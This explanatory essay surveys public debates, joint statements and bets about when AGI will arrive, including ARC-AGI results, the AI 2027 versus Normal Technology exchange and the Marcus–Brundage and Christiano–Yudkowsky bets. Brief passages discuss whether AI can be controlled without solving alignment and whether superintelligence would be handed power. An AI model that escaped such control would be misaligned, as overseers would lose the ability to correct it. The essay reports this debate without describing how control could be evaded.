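Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity, and he argues with guests about which step of the case for that view they reject. In the 53-minute episode *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (November 2025), he debated when AGI will arrive with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is as worried about AI as Shapira but expects AGI later.

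Shapira and Benson-Tilsen discussed a question meant to make skeptics commit to a specific prediction: what is the least impressive task that AI will not be able to do in two years? Skeptics can easily name something grand, like running a company or founding a new science, but hardly anyone would be surprised if AI still couldn't do it by then. If they have to name the easiest task they are confident AI won't be able to do, they could soon be proven wrong.

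The proposed task was to prove Cantor's theorem from scratch. The theorem implies that some infinite collections are larger than others, and the proof takes only a few lines once someone has thought of the right trick. The task shows why proposing a test may not settle a debate. The proof appears many times in every large language model's training data, so a fair test would need a model trained only on text without Cantor's work or anything influenced by it. Few people have a reason to build such a model, and if nobody had done so two years later, both men could keep their views.

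Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave his reasoning in more detail in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current line of research would lead to AGI by 2030. Demski put the chance of AGI by that year at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen thought that a strong mind required several deep ideas that nobody had had yet, of a kind most researchers never have. He also thought that giving researchers ten times as much time would not produce these ideas ten times as fast.

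Demski answered that developers had already changed their methods twice when the old ones approached a limit. At first, models learned only by imitating human text, so they were limited by the quality of human writing. From 2022 they also learned from people's judgments of their answers, which raised the limit to whatever people could recognize as good. From 2024 they trained on problems that a computer could check, where they might exceed human ability. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would teach models to have new ideas. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the thousands of false starts and small hunches that led to them, so the training data contains very little of the process of discovery.

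An attendee at an earlier live discussion between the two had offered another argument for a long wait. Demski could suggest a fix for each flaw in current AI, the attendee said, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski pointed out that a failed attempt does little harm in this kind of research, so a company that runs into an unexpected flaw can try again.

### Who changes their mind

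Demski reported a median for superintelligence that was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. Patel similarly changed his mind three or four times about an intelligence explosion while preparing to interview Kokotajlo and Alexander.

These changes are much larger than any the 2023 adversarial collaboration produced in its eight weeks. But they reversed depending on who was talking, so a survey taken just after one of those conversations would have reflected the influence of whoever spoke last. Demski had also become more settled on short timelines by 2025, and credited this to OpenAI's first reasoning model and the argument of *AI 2027* rather than to a debate.

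Debaters with a public position seem to change their views less. When Shapira discussed the show on another podcast, one topic was why guests, with one exception, never change their minds.

Shapira tried a different arrangement in June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. By his account, he defended three claims in turn: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a deadly outcome. Attendees came up one at a time to challenge a claim, and the audience voted on when to replace them. Separating the claims is an improvement, because someone who doubts the date can no longer drift into arguing about alignment. The voting is more doubtful, because the audience may cut off a dull exchange in which two people are slowly working out what they mean by "soon".

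Using a product changed at least one prominent skeptic's view faster than any of these formats did. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Wiblin recounts that two months later, after trying the latest coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was talking about coding tools and did not give a new date for AGI.

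### The ARC puzzles

In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast episode, from June 2024, Patel interviewed François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Unlike most of these debates, it led to a test that both sides could follow. Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns they have memorized, and that intelligence is the ability to deal with something new. In his view, a model could therefore become more useful without becoming more intelligent. Patel thought that larger models were already generalizing better, and that most human work involved less novelty than Chollet implied.

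Chollet had designed a set of puzzles in 2019, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this ability. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models at the time did badly on them. Alongside the interview, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced a contest with more than $1 million in prizes.

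Patel asked what Chollet would think if a model reached about 80% within a year. Chollet said it might well mean AI was on track for AGI, but he would have preferred to see that score from a model trained only on the basic knowledge the puzzles require. Six months later OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

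Unlike Kahneman's adversary, who explained away an unwelcome result, Chollet had stated his reservation about training beforehand, and he changed his forecast. He and Patel had started on opposite sides, but within about a year each had moved towards the other's position. In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models could now adapt to a new problem while working on it. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does, because current models didn't keep what they learned from one task to the next.

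The test also kept changing. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) introduced harder puzzles, on which o3 scored 3%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best models scored under 1%.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the third version, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

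Erdil and Besiroglu had also asked for unfamiliar games, though they had in mind full-length commercial ones. After o3's result, Chollet proposed the more general standard that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. New versions of the test are one way to check this. A model came close to a perfect score on the second version after about a year and a half, and on the third after about eight months.

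### How one audience responded

Podcast hosts rarely measure their listeners' views before and after a debate, so there is little evidence of how these events affect an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports such measurements from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for the next 13 minutes.

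About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The effect depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

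| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' confidence also rose the most. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values more easily. But the drop in experts' confidence comes from two people. If each was equally likely to gain or lose confidence, there was a one in four chance that both would lose it.

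The pattern among the other groups is probably not due to chance, but it could have several causes. The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. People who have just heard a forceful talk may give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously, and newcomers may do so more than others. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

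This audience was also unusual in that familiarity and worry were unrelated before the talk, unlike among the AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Presumably, people with little interest in the danger did not come to a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Kestin and Soares measured an audience's view of risk. They didn't measure the debaters' timelines or ask when advanced AI would arrive, so a listener could have become much more worried without changing their expected date.

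## Attempts by opponents to write down what they agree on

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. He and Kokotajlo talked on one podcast in November 2024, debated on another in 2025, and then helped write an article listing what they agreed on. They agreed on a good deal about policy and the next few years, but hardly at all on when AGI will arrive.

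### A 50% chance or less than 1%

Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (November 2024) is an episode of *Entanglements*, a podcast that looks for common ground between experts who disagree. The host, Brooke Borel, interviewed Kokotajlo and Narayanan separately and then brought them together. Both accepted a definition of AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable task on its own, so their disagreement about dates was not only about definitions. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave it at most 1% by 2029 or 2030, and thought it would be easier to persuade him that the chance was one in a million than that it was 50%.

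Moving from 1% to 50% would multiply Narayanan's odds by about a hundred. Cotra's 2023 dispute with Kokotajlo was over 25% or 50%, a threefold difference in odds.

Kokotajlo outlined much the same sequence as *AI 2027* later did, with superintelligence probably arriving within a year of AI taking over research coding, and asked where Narayanan expected events to diverge from it. Narayanan accepted some of this. He saw a "nontrivial chance" that AI research would be automated within five or ten years, because he considered it far simpler than being a doctor. But he thought there was a huge gap between automating that research and mastering thousands of other professions.

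If "nontrivial" meant a 10% chance by 2030, for example, Narayanan's 1% limit would imply at most a one in ten chance of AGI following by then. He reached his low figure partly by assuming that many separate things had to happen, each independently unlikely. Kokotajlo argues that they aren't independent, because automated researchers would invent the faster ways of learning that the other professions require. If he is right, multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent gives too low a figure.

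Narayanan also cited the field's record. He said people had wrongly predicted for 70 years that AGI was near, because each new method improves quickly before levelling off, and those who live through the rapid improvement think their moment is special.

He guessed that they would find it easier to agree on policy. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, given how differently they saw the technology, and tested it by proposing laws requiring AI companies to report their progress towards AGI to the public and the government. Narayanan strongly supported the idea.

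Kokotajlo also moved toward Narayanan's view of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Narayanan said that if people ever depend on alignment to keep them safe, "we've already lost". Kokotajlo liked this and wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. He made much the same point in the 2025 debate, so the change seems to have lasted. This change, which did not concern when AGI will arrive, is the clearest sign in these exchanges that one man influenced the other.

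### What "normal technology" means

Narayanan set out his position with Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared on 15 April 2025, 12 days after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be both normal and important. They claim that AI affects society through a series of steps in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. They expect the economy to take decades to transform, even if researchers invent new methods very quickly.

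Narayanan puts little weight on a date for AGI because, if benefits and harms come from using AI, the day a laboratory builds a particular system matters less. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he and Kapoor published later in 2025, adds that people might not know whether AGI had been built even after the fact. The two men also think the future is partly a matter of choice, and their essay recommends how to treat AI as well as predicting what it will do. They aimed to describe the median outcome, without attaching probabilities.

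Their view is hard to test with the evidence timeline forecasters usually watch. According to the guide, neither the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough announced tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of it. But they have made some predictions that events could contradict, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections.

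They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like*. They consider its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. This is only one essay, but it fits their claim that knowing what AI can do is a poor guide to how it will affect society.

### Whether capability turns into power

On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan what an alternative to *AI 2027* would look like and when the two stories would diverge. Narayanan found it hard to pick one scenario from a wide range, but said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo thought so too. In *AI 2027*, the dramatic progress of 2027 happens inside AI companies and reaches the wider economy only in 2028, so an ordinary-looking 2027 would not show which of them was right.

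Narayanan accepted a summary of his position, which was that he doubted both that superintelligence was coming soon and that it would transform the economy quickly if it did. Kokotajlo defined superintelligence as AI better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, even if only slightly. Narayanan answered that most tasks are more like writing than chess. Extra calculation helps enormously in chess, but a writer is limited by what anyone knows about the world and by how persuasive a text can be. He asked why AI only a little better than people should cause a dramatic acceleration.

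Kokotajlo answered by comparing the best people with good ones. He guessed that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligent managers would outdo SpaceX by a similar margin. They might then convert the economy in a third or a fifth of the time the United States took to convert its factories in the Second World War. This is roughly how he got one year instead of 20. Narayanan objected that a faster surgeon does little to speed up a whole hospital. Kokotajlo's comparison partly meets this objection, because SpaceX had to go through every stage of designing, testing and building rockets. But the factor of five was an offhand guess, and one company's lead over a rival is weak evidence about how fast a whole economy can change.

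They also disagreed about whether people would let AI do all this. Narayanan distinguishes an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what people permit it to do). Kokotajlo agreed that the two are separable in principle, but he expected companies with superintelligence to warn the government that China would deploy its own, and the government to give them what they wanted.

Narayanan thought that the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI would make most of the decisions, and that the law would keep them careful. For example, Canadian authorities had made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. Kokotajlo accepted that organizations were cautious at the time but did not expect their caution to last once AI offered them massive advantages. Narayanan expected the advantages in fields like law and medicine to be too slight to justify large risks.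 Their disagreement about power thus depends partly on their disagreement about capability, because a hospital would find it much harder to turn down a fivefold gain in efficiency than a 5% gain.

Narayanan's forecast is also hard to separate from his advice. He called handing over such power a choice "that we will not make", and worried that *AI 2027* would encourage the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo said this was his greatest worry about the scenario too, but that he had published it anyway because the companies were already aiming for that future. He said he would give up around March 2028 in the scenario, when superintelligence has already been built and its makers are closely tied to the government. Narayanan said he would retire sooner, once national policy revolved around the race to AGI.

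### The eleven statements

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop that Kapoor attended with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint article based on conversations with both teams, and the others revised it until they felt it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

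The article avoids the vague term "AGI" and defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such AI could do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply. The first two of the article's 11 statements are that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accepted that their view would fail if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

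Other predictions on the list commit the authors to much less. They all thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but someone who considers that 20% likely and someone who considers it 80% likely can both call it possible. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

The boldest shared prediction was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. In April they had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed to the statement then. The article attributes the later dates to events and to improvements in the team's model, so these, rather than Narayanan's arguments, seem to have made the agreement possible.

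One forecast that both teams agreed on already looks wrong, if mathematics counts as science. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures by autumn 2026.

The article also records what the teams still disagreed about:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within ten years | Not soon; no median given |
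| What do high test scores show? | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | Little about real jobs, many of which humans will do better for at least 50 years |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Capabilities grow very rapidly | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
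| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Other controls will help manage it |

The last six statements are mostly about policy. Both teams wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and agreed that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous. These measures make sense to both teams because each measure would help people find out which team is right, or limit the damage if a team's own forecast is wrong.

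Narayanan and Kapoor consider such policies more important than shared beliefs. In their guide, they warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* could produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They also thought Scott Alexander's written reply to their essay mostly failed to address their argument. Alexander treated self-improving AI as a crux, but they did not, because they thought better technical design could not overcome obstacles outside the system. They preferred moderated conversations edited before publication, in which people can ask stupid questions.

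### What would change Narayanan's mind

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), an earlier conversation between Cotra and Narayanan in the same magazine, did more to identify evidence about when AGI will arrive. They discussed Narayanan's claim that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organizations. This takes time, and people are reluctant to let an unreliable system practice on them when its mistakes are serious.

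As in her 2023 dialogue with Erdil, Cotra thought transfer learning might remove the limit. She suggested that after 10 million practice runs on video games, an AI might need 10,000 real examples, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer. If developers could collect 100,000 examples a year, a rate chosen here for illustration, collecting enough would take about five weeks instead of a century.

Narayanan named several results that would count against his view. The most convincing would be an AI that learned mostly in a laboratory to do a real-world task, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable shopping agent would also be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect high costs to last. A general personal assistant that worked well from the start in 2025 or 2026 would also be a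 big shift. These results would test his view better than exam scores do, because they would show whether AI can become reliable without years of practice on the job.

Cotra worried that AI companies would put most of their effort into speeding up their own research and neglect ordinary products. Outsiders might then see little change until a very capable system appeared, so slow adoption elsewhere would be weak evidence of how close one was. She asked Narayanan to imagine finding that AI inside these companies was leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views, and both supported rules that would let people check for this.

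Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since reported that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This shows that AI has greatly changed engineering there, but the amount of code doesn't measure how far managers defer to AI or how much faster the research goes.

Cotra asked most of the questions, and she didn't name a comparable result that would lengthen her own timelines. If successful transfer would support her view, repeated failures should count against it, but she didn't say how many failures it would take, or over what period. Narayanan conceded to her that he could see a case for some kind of pause in AI development if a trial gave compelling evidence that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox, and if a pause would actually keep that ability from attackers.

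### Narayanan's side in late 2026

The opponents still disagreed on some policies in 2026. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against most government restrictions on which models companies may release. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses, and acknowledged that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. Kokotajlo had told Narayanan that the time to intervene was before anyone built superintelligence.

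By November, Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI progress had moved somewhat closer to the concerns raised in *AI 2027*. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization that will study, among other things, whether AI is starting to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed this possibility in their original essay. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think people and organizations will set the pace of change, and they give no date for AGI.

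The joint article called for measurements that could distinguish the two futures in advance, and the new organization plans to provide some. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They will therefore repeatedly ask AI agents to do open-ended AI research and have experts review the papers. In the first trial, the reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Better papers would support Kokotajlo's forecast for AI research, but would not show how quickly a hospital or a bank would hand its work over to AI.

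## Bets on what AI will be able to do by a given date

Bettors have to agree on a deadline and criteria in advance, and whoever is wrong pays. A joint statement can be looser, and Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team could all sign one saying that something was "possible". Public claims about AGI are also often much vaguer than bets. In September 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said that AGI was here or had begun with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

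### What the odds reveal

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by then. Marcus is the skeptic who later debated Kokotajlo, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

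Someone who risks R to win W gains on average only if their chance of winning is above R ÷ (R + W). For Brundage, who risks $20,000 to win $2,000, this is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. The bet favors Marcus whenever AI's chance of success is lower than that. Even someone who thought AI had an 80% chance of doing eight tasks should have taken Marcus's side, because the average gain would be 0.2 × $20,000 − 0.8 × $2,000, or $2,400.

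The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident, but they are almost no evidence of what Marcus believed. The two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which is a clearer sign of his view.

Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad deal. In January 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

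### Ten tasks, of which Brundage needs eight

A panel acceptable to both men will judge the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They will ask whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a system for it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The bettors left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

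The judges have not had to rule yet, so the right-hand column here is only a rough assessment:

| Task | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Probably close |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Close, but models still invent facts |
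| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Met for some small games, uncertain for large ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Close, with the same weakness |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" may be |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Doubtful |
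| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Doubtful |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, because of results in mathematics |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably close |

The evidence on games is strong but limited to small puzzles. The best models now score highly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but "almost any new video game" includes much bigger ones. For code, Redwood Research's finding about very large projects applied only to work that is easy to check, and a conversation with a non-expert rarely produces a specification clear enough to make checking easy.

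The last task became more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. A system must now convert proofs from 20 papers in different fields, all of which build on mathematics that computer libraries already contain or nearly contain. It must get all 20 right, so a system that succeeds with 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing.

Marcus and Brundage describe the last four tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. If AI can do the first six, Brundage still needs two of these four to win. Discoveries and proofs look the most likely, so he could win even if AI writes no great books or screenplays. If AI fails at just one of the first six, he needs three of the four, and at least one must be the books or the screenplays. On this reasoning, his chances look much better than 17%, but 91% looks too high.

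The wiki page *Miles Brundage* quotes a complaint by Scott Alexander that Brundage had given Marcus too easy a bet. Marcus's public statements suggested that modern AI was mostly hype, yet he could win even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery but its books fell slightly short of Pulitzer quality. That outcome is still possible. A win for Marcus would show that AI had not met a very demanding standard, but readers might easily take it as support for his much broader skepticism.

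### The Turing test bet of 2002

The model for bets of this kind is one between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In the test, judges chat by text with people and a machine and try to pick out the machine. The bet was the first that the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, agreed to administer. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake.

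*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) specifies how long the conversations should last and how skilled the judges should be, which Alan Turing had left open. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. Each bettor, or someone representing his views, sits on a three-person committee that works out the details.

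These rules proved useful in 2014, when people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he found the chatbot lacking and did not claim to have won the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

The drawback is that testing is expensive. Before the final session in 2029, a bettor or committee member who calls for a test has to raise the money for it, and each session requires at least three trials. A computer might therefore be able to pass years before anyone tests it. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass before 2030.

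### The 2021 search for a disagreement

Unlike Kurzweil and Kapor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had trouble identifying what they disagreed about. In written debates in 2021, they argued about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected AI to have large economic effects well before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought AGI might simply happen one day, just as the Wright brothers' first flight happened regardless of earlier trends in transport.

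Ajeya Cotra, who took part, explained that the first flight did not contradict Christiano's view, because it broke records that few people were trying to break and aircraft needed years of investment before they changed travel. Both men could explain the same history with their theories, and Christiano wanted predictions on record so that they could not also explain the next five years of AI after the fact.

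In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra suggested taking a basket of AI tests and betting on how many would improve faster than the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky predicted that this would fail because he and Christiano each thought their own worldview matched ordinary reality, so both would look up the existing trend and forecast that it would continue. Each would then complain that the other's theory should have predicted something else, and they would "fail to bet".

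Yudkowsky also expected most measurable trends to continue for a while, partly because developers work to improve the scores. He thought a person's sense of whether an AI was intelligent would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. Christiano and colleagues considered looking for questions where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, which would at least test whether his way of thinking gave him an advantage.

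Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they disagreed about whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest with six difficult problems for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4%, but doubled his figure after looking through ten years of past papers and noticing how often four correct answers had been enough for gold.

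### A gold medal and what it proved

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the final terms of Paul Christiano's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that contest, and less than a 4% chance that it could solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6. Instead of staking money, the two agreed how much credit the winner should get.

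Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so winning one would count for more than failing to win one. Yudkowsky had put the probability at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by two to one, or one bit of evidence. The lack of one would favor Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who had trusted them equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky in the first case and 52% for Christiano in the second. Some readers thought even these shifts were too large, because neither man had spent long on the question.

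Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He warned, though, that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Other questions would have tested their theories better, but they had not found one they disagreed on.

OpenAI announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the same for Google DeepMind. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

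Before that, traders had argued over what the bet meant. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest it was tested on. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disputed whether a new model would count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. If AI had first reached gold standard in autumn 2025, the winner could have depended on which reading was used.

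The medal was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both systems solved the same five problems, which happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. Both failed the sixth, which was much harder than anything AI had solved. The result therefore gives no reason to fault Christiano's other forecast.

A former contestant warned in 2022 that, in a favorable year, specialized programs might score 35 points out of 42 without being remotely able to solve the hardest problem. The winning systems did score 35, but OpenAI's was a general language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, which made it more impressive than the specialized solver the contestant had imagined. After Christiano conceded, one reader of the original post admitted to losing track of which beliefs had produced the disagreement.

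### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both then skeptical of short timelines, responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, they offered to risk $1 for every $3 the other side put up.

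Barnett later reviewed the milestones and was shocked by how badly he had chosen nearly all of them:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% doesn't show great competence |
| A training run that used over 10³⁰ FLOP or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily reach this |
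| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the IMO | Probably easier than Christiano had suggested |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Still a good choice |
| Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive farther than that in their lives |

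The "no more than one" rule also made the bet riskier than it looked. If each milestone had an independent 25% chance, AI would have a 56% chance of reaching at least two. The milestones were related, since better language models would help with several at once. But someone who thought each one unlikely could easily have overlooked how likely AI was to reach at least two.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 for 2030. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that AI would reach at least two milestones for his bet to be worthwhile. Barnett thought he would probably lose that bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

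The odds confused some readers, who saw Barnett and Besiroglu as arguing against short timelines while offering terms that seemed to accept them. One objected that someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to take a bet that requires over 70% confidence in something related. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone expecting AGI soon should consider them easy to reach. His answer is reasonable, but it also means AI could reach the milestones without AGI being close.

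Within months, Google's model Minerva got about half the MATH problems right. Barnett then downloaded the problems and saw that many were simple. He had relied on descriptions of them as hard, and on an earlier best score of 6.9%, which came from a small and outdated model. He thought he had mainly learned that the test was easier than he had assumed. One of his opponents replied that if existing models had been able to do so much all along, that was itself a reason to shorten his timelines.

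Disputes over wording began years before the first deadline. After GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, one commenter said that milestone had been met, but the terms required more than 80% on each of 57 subjects. Another pointed to a British plan for a £900 million supercomputer, and Barnett explained that the $1 billion condition applied to a single training run. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

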